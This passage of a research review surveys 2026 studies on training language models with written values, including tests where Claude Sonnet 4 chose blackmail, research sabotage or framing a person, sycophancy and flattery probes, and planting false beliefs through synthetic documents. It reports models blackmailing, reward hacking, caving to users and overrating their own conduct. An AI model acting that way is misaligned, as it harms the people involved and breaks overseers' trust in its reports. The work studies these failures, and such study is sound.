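*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, put the reasons into the examples themselves. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Without further training, the model took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. The researchers then generated thousands of similar situations, in which the assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only the answers in which the assistant declined to use it.

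Training on about 10,000 of these refusals, some 30 million tokens, reduced the rate of wrong actions in the test only to 15%. This is a small effect, given that every example showed the right action and closely resembled the test cases.

The researchers next changed how they generated the refusals, giving Claude extra instructions such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to object openly to an unjust rule while leaving the final decision to people. They removed the instructions from the training data, so the model learned only from the resulting answers, which were more likely to discuss ethics. With the best instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. Results were similar when they trimmed every set to exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the improvement did not come from having more examples.

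| Examples used in training | Approximate size | Harmful acts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Assistant declines the harmful option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant declines and discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Same kind of examples, larger set | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Assistant advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

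The assistant declines in both sets, so the comparison holds its choice constant, but it does not compare reasons with no reasons. In a sample refusal generated without extra instructions, an assistant for a boat repair yard decides against sabotaging a rival system because sabotage "would compromise my integrity", which is already a brief reason. In a sample from the better set, the assistant works through its obligations, recognises that the measure used to judge it is unfair, and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The second answer contains fuller reasons, but it also includes a plan for what to do besides refusing. A model trained on such answers may have learned that there is usually an honest way to object, which is a lesson about conduct as much as about values.

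The habit of deliberating is harder to rule out as an explanation here than in the Qwen experiments. Kutasov and colleagues switched off Claude's private reasoning in these datasets, so "reasoning" means the explanation that the user sees. A model that learns to write such explanations before it acts might notice objections it would otherwise miss. Separating the effect of this habit from the effect of the ethical content would require a control in which the assistant deliberates at equal length about something irrelevant to ethics, such as the cost of each option, and still declines.

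An answer that gives its reasons both states a value and demonstrates it. "I am opposed to deception, so I will not alter the records" names a value, gives it as a motive and shows the assistant acting on it. The improvement from 15% to 3% therefore can't be attributed to declarative training alone. Documents can also combine the two. Baines and colleagues found that their documents were less effective without worked cases.

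### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most striking result in *Teaching Claude Why* came from training examples that did not tempt the assistant. In these examples, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical problem, usually because they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let software act against attackers without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure and says the decision belongs with the operations teams, leadership and perhaps regulators. It then suggests separating actions that are easy to undo from those that could cut off customers.

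Three million tokens of such advice reduced harmful acts about as much as 85 million tokens of refusals built to resemble the test. The model could not have copied the right action from its training, which included no examples of an assistant declining to save itself. The version trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour than the versions trained on either set of refusals. The advice therefore probably taught something more general than how to pass one test.

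However, the advice was closer to the test than it looks. To generate the scenarios, Kutasov and colleagues first described the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests, and asked Claude which principles in Anthropic's constitution seemed relevant. The theme of the power-grid answer is respect for human oversight, which the assistant also needs when its managers decide to replace it.

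The quality of the text mattered a great deal. In the last step of the process, Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without that step, the trained model's rate of harmful acts was 19%, close to where it had started. Omitting a different step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, gave a rate of 2%, which was within the margin of error. The unrevised answers were already written under instructions to follow the constitution, so many of them presumably contained reasons too. If so, giving reasons is not enough, and the benefit depends on which reasons are given and how well the answer expresses the principle. Kutasov and colleagues do not isolate what the rewriting changed, and they say they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work.

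Training on advice can also teach habits of style. Google DeepMind's team, which used similar data, tried to teach "appropriate agency" with examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague questions. The model then asked for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable by itself, but there were too many of the same kind. In another test, the team removed examples that opened by validating the user's feelings, and such openings fell from 26% to 20% of the model's answers. The model's tendency to endorse a simulated patient's delusions hardly changed, so in this test the habit of style was at least partly separate from the improvement in conduct.

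### The same reasons behind a stock phrase

Safety training often pairs an explanation with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took 256 refusals of harmful requests and separated the stock phrase from the explanation. They trained copies of several base models on the phrase alone, the explanation alone, or both, together with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions. They then asked the models harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

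Llama-3.1-8B answered 46% of these questions after training on the formula, 65% after training on the explanations, and 40% after training on the explanations with the formula placed first. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, showed the same pattern, with 55%, 76% and 52%. All of these copies complied with at most 6% of the truly harmful requests in either test set. The explanations helped the models distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones, but not when the formula came first.

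Kim and Kim's further tests show that using the same opening every time causes much of the problem. When they put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, Llama's answers to the harmless questions fell from 65% to 45%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Varying the wording of the refusal only partly fixed the problem. This supports the worry behind the wording reading.

The content of the reasons also mattered. Explanations that named the requested act and its risk ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") led Llama to answer 75% of the harmless questions, against 63% for explanations that referred only to "this kind of behavior". The more specific explanations came with slightly more compliance with harmful requests. The main gap between the formula and the explanations remained after controlling for length, so the extra text is unlikely to explain it. The experiments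 used demonstrations of refusing, not documents about a value, but they isolate the effect of giving a reason better than the experiments on agents do.

### Reasons that a model can repeat

The strongest evidence against the importance of reasons comes from Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. One version gave no reason for the rules. In another, the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The last derived the other four rules from the one about America. For example, the model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

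The models learned these reasons. After training on documents, examples and rewards from an AI judge, the model with assigned rules explained its choices by citing its constitution, and the model with American reasons cited benefits to America. The models' behaviour differed much less than their explanations. In a test of harmful acts by agents, the versions with bare and assigned rules did somewhat worse than the original model, and the version with American reasons did about as well. In a test of lying, the models lied less after training on documents and examples, but the rate returned almost to its original level after the reinforcement learning, even though the judge rewarded answers that fitted a constitution with a rule about honesty.

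The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. The three versions learned to give harmful answers at about the same rate, and they made similar arguments that the rule against harm did not apply. Giving reasons had almost eliminated this kind of reinterpretation in the Qwen models.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues did not reward their models for misbehaving, and a reason that helps a model read a rule correctly may not outweigh a reward for reading it wrongly. The reason given, America's reputation, also offers little guidance on whether a particular request is harmful, whereas the reasons in the Qwen experiments directly addressed the temptation in the test. Khursheed and colleagues trained one fairly small model once on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

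Their study also gives some evidence that the model's rules did not depend on the reason it gave for them. Later reinforcement learning often weakened its preference for America, which was supposed to justify its other rules. If the model had avoided harm for America's sake, its rule against harm should have weakened faster than the same rule in the other versions. The rule held up about as well in all of them, which suggests that the model had learned the rule and its justification as separate things.

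## Measurements of how networks represent values

Khursheed and colleagues compared their models' explanations with their behaviour. Researchers can also measure a network's activations to see whether training changed the variable that a reader would expect it to change, based on the value's description.

### Forty-nine values, trained one at a time

Someone who trains an assistant to give honest feedback on poems will probably expect it to become more honest about business plans too, because both behaviours are described as honest. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tests how far such expectations hold. The study began with 211 behaviours that other researchers had extracted from Anthropic's constitution, then removed duplicates and behaviours that nobody could judge from a single exchange, which left 66 values. One of these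 is "giving accurate overall impressions rather than technically true but misleading answers", which would cover a charity that reported only its one good measure.

The researchers worked with four base models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 7 to 32 billion weights. They trained a separate copy of each model on each value, using two methods. Preference training used 4,000 pairs of answers per value and pushed the model towards the answer in each pair that better fitted the value. Demonstration training used 5,000 chats per value. Public preference data contained enough pairs for only 49 of the 66 values, so the main comparison covers those 49.

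To see what each copy had learned, Liu and colleagues generated 11,188 situations in which two values recommend different actions. Another model rated how much each response served the value in question. The trained model's score for a value, between 0 and 1, is its average rating over all the situations that involve that value.

The generalization score from one value to another measures how much training a model on the first changes its score on the second. A rise is divided by the most the score could have risen, and a fall by the most it could have fallen. If *a* is the score before training and *a*′ the score after it, the generalization score is (*a*′ − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*) for a rise and (*a*′ − *a*) ÷ *a* for a fall. For example, suppose a base model scores 0.60 for accurate overall impressions. If training on a different value, such as resisting pressure to agree with a crowd, raises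 that score to 0.80, the generalization score is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.5. If training lowers it to 0.45, the generalization score is −0.15 ÷ 0.60, or −0.25.

| Score before training | Score after training | Calculation | Generalization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 ÷ 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 ÷ 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.45 ÷ 0.95 | −0.47 |

The last row shows why falls have their own divisor. An earlier version of the score divided every change by the room left for improvement. That would have given this row a score of −0.45 ÷ 0.05, or −9, and a few such cases would have outweighed the rest. Still, all the versions the researchers tried ranked the pairs of values almost identically.

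Training closed an average of 26% to 42% of the gap on the trained value, depending on the model and the method. It also changed many other values considerably. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen model after preference training, the average generalization score was 0.33 for the trained value, and the average effect on other values, ignoring direction, was 0.18.

### Which similarities predicted the side effects

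Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the side effects before any training. If two values are similar in the right sense, training on one should raise the other, so the researchers compared several measures of similarity by their rank correlation with the generalization scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the pairs by similarity gave the same order as ordering them by score, and 0 would mean that similarity did not help predict the scores.

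The simplest measure compared the written descriptions of the values. A text-embedding model, a small network that gives passages with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, converted each description into a list. The similarity of these lists had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the generalization scores.

Another measure used the base models' activations. The researchers prompted a model to answer questions in favour of a value and then against it, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. Researchers call the resulting direction in the activations a persona vector. The best activation-based measures reached a correlation of 0.45.

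Neither figure could have reached 1, because the similarity of two values is the same in both directions, while the effects of training might not be. For example, training on honest feedback might raise resistance to crowds more than training on resistance to crowds raises honest feedback. Liu and colleagues estimated that a measure that is the same in both directions could reach about 0.89 at best. Activations predicted the effects of training much better than descriptions did, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

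The same embedding model predicted the side effects substantially better when given the answers for and against each value instead of the descriptions. The weak result for descriptions was therefore not simply due to a weak embedding model. The descriptions lacked the relevant information, or at least lacked it in a form that this model could use.

How a value was taught affected generalization more than which model learned it. Liu and colleagues compared the tables of generalization scores across their eight combinations of model and method. Tables for different models trained by the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, while tables for the two methods correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69, even when the model was the same. The two methods also used different data, so the gap may come from the examples rather than the training procedure. Both methods used the same description of each value,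 but its side effects still differed considerably.

The researchers also applied the same measures to sets of values. They trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen model on 64 sets of six values each, then inserted an answer that went against the set into a conversation, as though the model had written it. The user's next message was "Tell me more." Models were more likely to return to their values when the six values had similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity of the values' descriptions was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

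### Descriptions that the trained models never read

These results weaken the assumption that training a model on one value also teaches it values with similar definitions. A developer who groups values by their descriptions and trains on one from each group should not count on the model learning the rest. But the experiment does not test whether a model connects a value's name to the intended value, because Liu and colleagues taught every value by example. A model with the value's description in its instructions generated the training chats, but the copies trained on those chats never saw the description.

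The comparison of descriptions also did not measure how the trained network itself understands the words. It used a separate, much smaller text-embedding model, which may rate two phrases as close because they share a subject. For example, two of the 66 values are helping users with legal but risky choices and declining to enable self-destructive habits. Both descriptions concern people who may hurt themselves, but the values often lead to opposite answers. Each description is also a single phrase of perhaps 20 words, whereas documents about a value can run to millions of words and include cases that distinguish it from similar values.

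The persona vectors depend on words more than the contrast between 0.05 and 0.45 suggests. Liu and colleagues derived them from answers the base model gave under instructions that stated a value or its opposite. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that this kind of vector requires only a plain-language description of the trait. So the activations that predicted the side effects came from a network acting on its own reading of a description. This mildly favours the case for declarative training, because the network's reading of the words contained information about how the value would generalize. But another model first discarded the answers that did not fit the value, so the vectors exclude any cases where the network badly misread the description.

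Liu and colleagues also generated no situations for pairs of values with very similar descriptions, since conflicts between them are hard to invent. Those pairs still count in the correlations, because each score averages over a value's conflicts with the other values. But the model never had to choose between two values with nearly the same description, where a mistaken binding would be most visible.

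Testing whether a model links a value's name to the intended value would require training it on statements about that value. Researchers could train a model only on documents about giving accurate overall impressions. They could then check whether its activations had shifted along the vector for that value or along the vector for something that often appears with it in text, such as getting thanked by the user.

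### False facts that documents taught

Documents about an assistant can have little effect on a model that does not accept them as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured how deeply models accept claims in synthetic documents, using false facts instead of values. For each fact, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents that treated it as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Some facts were believable, such as invented recent news. Others were wrong on a technical point, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. A few were absurd, such as a new law of gravity.

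The model used most of these facts in tasks that only indirectly involved them. For example, after reading that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, it might be asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Its belief in most of the facts also fell only slightly when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense.

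Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the planted facts. It usually classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the false claim was among the most absurd. Asserting the false claim in the prompt gave much the same result, but models that had only the prompt often gave up the claim when another model argued with them. A classifier can therefore mark a statement as true even when the model is only weakly committed to it.

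They also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in it, then trained classifiers on these and 20 facts they had not planted, looking for any single direction that separated true from false across all of them. Each classifier had to judge a fact it had not seen. The classifiers detected most of the planted falsehoods, so a trace of the difference remained in the network. But the classifiers missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated before.

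The trace that the classifiers detect may not be disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the classifiers relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text. A writer who wants a model to treat "this assistant is honest" as ordinary knowledge should probably write about it in an ordinary tone.

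The invented recent events are the most relevant facts for values, since pretraining also contains nothing that contradicts a statement about an assistant that did not yet exist. Encouragingly, these events were the hardest to distinguish from real knowledge, but Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test beliefs about right and wrong. A model might also believe a statement deeply but misunderstand a word in it, for example by accepting that its character is honest as firmly as it accepts the boiling point of water, while connecting "honest" with whatever people call honest rather than with honesty itself.

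### Truth and what people believe

On the approval reading, the network learns that "honest" means whatever people would praise as honest. A developer can avoid this only if the network represents the truth separately from what people believe, so that "honest" can refer to the truth instead.

Questions about popular misconceptions are one way to check, because the common answer to them is wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares methods that judge an answer from the model's stated or implied confidence with classifiers that use its activations. On a test of misconceptions, the confidence methods scored between 0.44 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about what guessing would give, while the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.94. The model confidently repeated the misconceptions, but its activations carried information about which answer was correct. On ordinary questions,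 the two kinds of method did about equally well.

The classifiers had an advantage, though, because the researchers trained them on answers labelled correct or incorrect. A method that looked for a truth signal without labels scored from 0.54 to 0.85. Training on documents that name a value is similar to using the unlabelled method, unless the documents include cases where truth and popular belief differ.

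In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures and then examined its activations. They compared false statements that a figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible "aether", with equally false statements on the same subjects that the figure would have rejected. One direction in the activations distinguished what people of the time believed from what they did not. Its similarity to the direction that distinguished true from false was −0.003, on a scale where 0 means that two directions are unrelated, so the network represented whether people held these beliefs separately from whether the beliefs were true.

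The same study measured how far training changes what a model represents as true. It used a scale from 0, the model's typical score for false statements, to 1, its typical score for true ones. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in a character's voice made the model speak convincingly as that character, but raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged on one of these beliefs, the model stood by it 14% of the time. A longer method trained the model to prefer answers written to fit a short constitution for the character, then fine-tuned it on the character's descriptions of itself. This raised the scores by 0.12, and the model stood by the false beliefs 62% of the time.

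Written self-description may therefore affect a model more deeply than sample answers do, but the longer method included much more training of several kinds, so Sturgeon and colleagues cannot attribute the difference to the text alone. Other training changed the network more without describing any character. Models that had become generally harmful from training on bad medical advice shifted by 0.28 on falsehoods such as the denial of historical atrocities. The size of the change in a network therefore does not show whether its training described a value.

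Ying and colleagues trained classifiers that told ordinary truths from falsehoods almost perfectly, then tested them on flattery. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, repeated them with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer, and kept the cases in which the model abandoned its own answer for the user's. The classifiers scored only about 0.55 at detecting these lies. A classifier trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on all of them, so a common signal existed, but training on factual statements alone did not find it.

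The training that turns a base model into an assistant widened the gap between how models represent flattery and how they represent falsehood. Classifiers for ordinary truths detected flattery with a score of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but scored 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. This suggests that documents linking honesty to factual accuracy could leave flattery largely unchanged, because the assistant represents going along with a user differently from stating a falsehood. If so, when a model reads the documents may also matter, since the two representations are closer together before assistant training. Both points are inferences, because Ying and colleagues did not train models on documents.

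It is also not entirely clear what classifiers detect when they appear to detect truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the notion of truth in pretrained models as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, which is close to what most writers believe. The result on misconceptions seems to contradict this, but people often write about a misconception in order to correct it, so most of the relevant text may be right. For questions on which nearly all the writing is mistaken, none of these measurements shows that a network represents the truth separately from what most writers believe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds that some models lack a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more likely to have one.

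### Removing a concept while the model learns

If a network represents the unwanted reading separately, researchers could try to prevent training from using it. In concept ablation fine-tuning, they remove the activations that represent the unwanted reading while the model trains on examples that fit both the intended reading and the unwanted one. The model can't use that representation to produce the right answers, so training shouldn't strengthen it, and the model has to rely on something else.

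To teach honesty, developers would ablate the variable for what the user wants to hear, then train on the usual chats in which the true answer is also the welcome one. Flattery could then no longer explain the answers. The method relies on examples strengthening whichever variables are active, which may also be the mechanism behind the cheese experiment. Documents might activate the intended variable, while ablation deactivates an unwanted one.

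*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a single-author paper, reports a small experiment with a method closely related to this one. The model had learned an unwanted behaviour and showed it 88% of the time. According to the paper's title, such behaviour comes from training text that warned against it. Four features, meaning components of the activations, were unusually active when the behaviour occurred. Setting them to zero while the model wrote its answers left the rate at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the same features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of programming skill.

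The author concludes that the behaviour was spread over many features and pathways, so others took over when four of them were missing, while fine-tuning could change the weights themselves. This is plausible, but the result supports the method only if the same fine-tuning leaves the behaviour in place without holding the features at zero. The experiment also removed something the model had already learned, whereas documents about values are meant to determine which of two readings the model learns in the first place.

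Another technique does the reverse during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes work by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors for unwanted traits. Changes in a model's personality during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the matching vector. When the researchers pushed the activations along the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, the model acquired less of the trait. The push probably produces the trait that the training examples would otherwise teach, so the weights do not have to change to produce it. The push stops when training ends, and the trait it produced disappears.

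Chen and colleagues also used the vectors before training to flag examples that would bring out a trait. A developer could apply the same check to her documents. If articles in which grateful users praise an honest assistant scored high on the vector for flattery, she could rewrite them before training the model on them.

Steering a network's activations may have unintended effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the earlier tests did not measure whether this kind of steering weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests. The side effects that Liu and colleagues found are a reason to check, since changing one value usually changes others.

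Both techniques require a developer to know which rival reading to suppress and to find it in the network. The results on flattery show that she could easily miss it, because a classifier trained on factual statements would have been almost no help. To find the variable for what a user wants to hear, she needs labelled cases in which it differs from the truth, and she could have written those same cases into her documents. She has no such cases for the policy of saying what the best-informed grader believes, so she has no reliable way to find the variable she would need to remove.

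## What developers report from training models on written values

AI companies also train the models they sell on written values, and some have published the results. These reports are useful because a company can use far more text and stronger models than most outside researchers can. But the company that reports a result also wrote the values, chose the tests and usually supplied the model that graded the answers. It also changes many parts of its training between releases, so good behaviour in a released model doesn't show how much the written values contributed.

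### Articles and stories about a constitution

Anthropic calls its description of Claude's intended character a constitution. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced the current version, the company says the document explains its intentions and reasons, and warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default. Carlsmith's argument for human-like motives depends on the same expectation.

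Kutasov and colleagues tested training on documents as well as on the refusals and the advice. They began with a guess about why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. Most of the models' safety training had been chat without tools, so it gave little guidance to an assistant working through a company's emails. The researchers think the models took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction tend to. To check this, they varied the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was named Claude than when it had a random name, although its rate of misconduct as Claude was still quite high.

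If the bad behaviour came partly from fiction, stories about well-behaved AIs might correct it. The researchers had a model write stories in which an AI acts as the constitution recommends, without aiming any of them at blackmail or the other tests. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation. It misbehaved significantly less than a copy trained only on the chats.

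The developers also wrote other documents about the constitution, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on a large set that emphasised the stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was probably so high because these copies had received very little safety training. Another mixture, of more than 300 million tokens, cut the rate from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million. This is a large effect for text that never mentions the test, but a model that blackmails someone in one case out of five is far from safe. Training on chats in which Claude advises users had cut the rate to about 1% with only 3 million tokens, though that training started from a finished model.

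All the copies had the same chat training, so the documents very probably caused the improvement. It is harder to tell which documents caused it. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of these stories showed an AI with good "mental health", which sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. Such a story shows an AI at work and needn't name a value, so part of the gain may come from demonstrations told in the third person, much as the worked cases helped Baines and colleagues' clerks. A narrator can also state why a character told the truth, which someone watching an ordinary demonstration would have to guess.

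The researchers also trained separate models on documents and on chats with the same content. To make each chat, they wrote a question and used a lightly rephrased document as the answer. The models trained on documents remembered the constitution better and made up less about it, but their advantage was smaller on open questions about values. Slocum and colleagues had also found documents better than chats for teaching facts. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a network gets used to learning facts from articles during pretraining, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims might teach it that the assistant makes things up.

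Flat statements of how Claude behaves worked less well than documents that imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution as a student might in a school essay on a country's constitution. The researchers also instructed the writing model to vary the tone and make some documents neutral or critical. They did this to help models learn the constitution's contents and act on them. The variety may also help models distinguish acting on the constitution from earning praise, but the researchers did not test this.

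Anthropic's team worried that a model might recite the constitution without acting on it. Across their experimental models, those that recalled the text better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues read this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the content. But the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, which weakens this evidence, because more documents could improve recall and behavior independently.

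The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three of four copies of a small Claude model on the documents, then rewarded all four in situations that tested harmlessness, and the three kept their lead. But these rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents, so Anthropic's test included no contrary training. With the clerks, 164 contrary examples undid most of the effect of 190 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect these methods to stop a model learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it.

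### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

After the document training, Kutasov and colleagues asked the models the same open questions about values in two forms, one asking what Claude thinks and the other asking "what do you think?" The models answered the two forms differently, which the researchers take to mean that the models had not fully identified with the character in the documents. The difference remained after further training on chats in which the assistant answered in line with the constitution. Claude Opus 4.5, a released model, showed it too.

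A model that had learned part of the constitution as facts about someone else would behave this way, and it might not act on those facts when working as the bank's assistant Nora. The higher rate of sabotage under other names fits this explanation, although the researchers measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, which had not gone through the document training.

A less worrying explanation is that chat training also teaches an assistant how to talk about itself, for instance to be modest about whether it has opinions. That habit would change its answer to "what do you think?" but not how it acts. To decide between the explanations, a researcher could give a model trained on the constitution the same dilemma under three conditions, calling it Claude, calling it Nora and giving it no name. If it acted the same way each time, the gap would mostly reflect how the model has learned to talk about itself.

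Still, the documents clearly had some effect on behavior, since blackmail fell by more than two thirds in a test that required the model to act rather than give an opinion.

### Traits that Gemini could recite

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had less success training a model on documents. Using Li and colleagues' method, it first trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented Reddit threads, emails and research papers that described Gemini as having certain good traits, then on example chats that displayed those traits. The team deliberately made its tests unlike the training. In one, Gemini played a therapist while another model played a client who described increasingly strange delusions. In another, an AI auditor had five turns to try to make the model violate a trait, and could change its approach after each answer.

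The example chats improved results on every safety test, by varying amounts. The documents improved most of them and often added to the effect of the chats. But the team spent many weeks without a positive result from documents, and training on them often badly damaged the model's general abilities. The team thinks it helped to start from a model that had not yet learned to chat, because the documents then had no chat skills to erase.

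The team tested the model's knowledge of the traits by asking abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" and scoring how well each point in the answer matched a trait on the team's list. Training on documents taught this knowledge much better than training on chats did. The first models trained on documents could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

Anthropic's team worried about this failure. The two reports are compatible because a model may need little text to repeat a description but much more, or better, text before it acts on one. Both abilities could then grow together across Anthropic's range of models. A laboratory that measured only recall at an early stage would wrongly conclude that its method had worked.

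After the team tried to teach "appropriate agency", the model asked for clarification even of "What is 1+1?". This looks like the stereotype reading, because the model had reduced a broad trait to one typical act. However, the team trained it on example chats, not documents, and removed the trait's description from the chats first. The model may never have seen the words "appropriate agency" in them, in which case it couldn't have misread the phrase. The case shows that examples alone can produce a stereotype, and documents full of similar examples could presumably do the same.

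The team concluded more broadly that if too many documents have the form "if X, then Gemini does Y", the model learns "always do Y", because the documents underspecify the rule. Suppose that in each of 1,000 documents a user makes a vague request and Gemini asks what the user means. The rules "ask when the request is vague" and "always ask" predict every document equally well, and the second is simpler. Adding documents in which the request is clear and Gemini just answers it would rule out "always ask". Similarly, if every honest act in the documents is a confession or an unwelcome correction, a model could learn to find fault with everything, including work that has no faults.

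The team also removed what it called conversion arcs from its documents. In these stories, somebody is annoyed with Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right. The team suspected that the stories gave the model a muddled signal. The stories would also favour the approval reading, because Gemini always ends up with a grateful user, so the right act is always the one that is praised. The story of the false confession avoids this because the user is still angry at the end. The team did not test the effect of removing the arcs separately from its other changes.

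The model also picked up fixed phrases from the training data, which fits the view that it learns wording. When the team filtered out chats that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user, such openings fell from 52% to 41% of the model's answers, while its tendency to endorse delusions stayed about the same. The team thinks documents pass on fewer of these phrases than chats do because they aren't written in the format of an assistant's answer.

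The training could have made the model look better behaved than it was by weakening its ability to use tools. The example chats contained no tool use, and some models trained on them became worse at using tools. In a test where the harmful act requires a tool, a model that has forgotten how to use it may do no harm and even invent a reason for not acting. A score that counts only harmful acts would not distinguish this inability from restraint.

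### Asking models about their values

Asking a model is the simplest way to check whether it has learned a value, but its answers can differ from its choices. Economists call these stated and revealed preferences, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. In an example from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power when asked about health in Nigeria, then chose the action that expressed that value on the same topic.

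Several audits from 2025 and 2026 measure how well models' statements match their conduct with a correlation, which is negative if the two tend to go in opposite directions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared two models' stated rankings of a set of values with the rankings implied by their choices in risky dilemmas. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first in their choices. Their choices were more consistent across contexts than their statements were across five ways of asking, so some of the mismatch comes from unstable statements.

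In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and 3,000 scenarios based on requests for advice on Reddit. They also tested 55 people, whose questionnaire answers matched their choices only slightly better than the models' did, so people also have a gap between the values they state and the values they act on. Five of the models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones, yet all ten made almost identical choices. One might expect more variety if each company's written values strongly affected such choices, though perhaps ordinary advice seldom involves the points on which companies differ.

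In *Value Leakage* (2026), models' statements matched their conduct much more closely. The researchers told models to send money to a recipient through a tool that always returned an error, and measured how persistently each model tried. They also asked the models to rate from 0 to 100 how much they liked a donation to each recipient. The models tried harder for recipients they rated higher.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether a model's description of itself is about that model in particular. They covered nine public tests and twelve model versions from six laboratories. In the sycophancy test, for example, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject, and then asked the model to predict these rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

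Across all the tests, the models' predictions of their own conduct were almost unrelated to what they did when the predictions were based on a description of the situation. The predictions improved when the models saw the exact test questions. But when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", the answers predicted each model's conduct just as well, with a correlation of 0.28, against 0.24 for "you". Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. The word "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, the models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below that of a generic AI agent.

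| Audit | What the model said | What the model did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* | Ranked values when asked | Made choices in risky dilemmas | GPT-4o −0.12, Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.32 |
| Huang and colleagues | Filled in a values questionnaire | Made choices in advice scenarios | Models 0.3, people 0.4 |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Predicted its own rate of a behaviour | Showed the behaviour at a measured rate | 0.04 from a description, 0.24 with the test questions |
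| *Value Leakage* | Rated how much it liked each recipient | Persisted with a failing payment | Claude Opus 4.8 0.62, GPT-5.5 0.50, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.42 |

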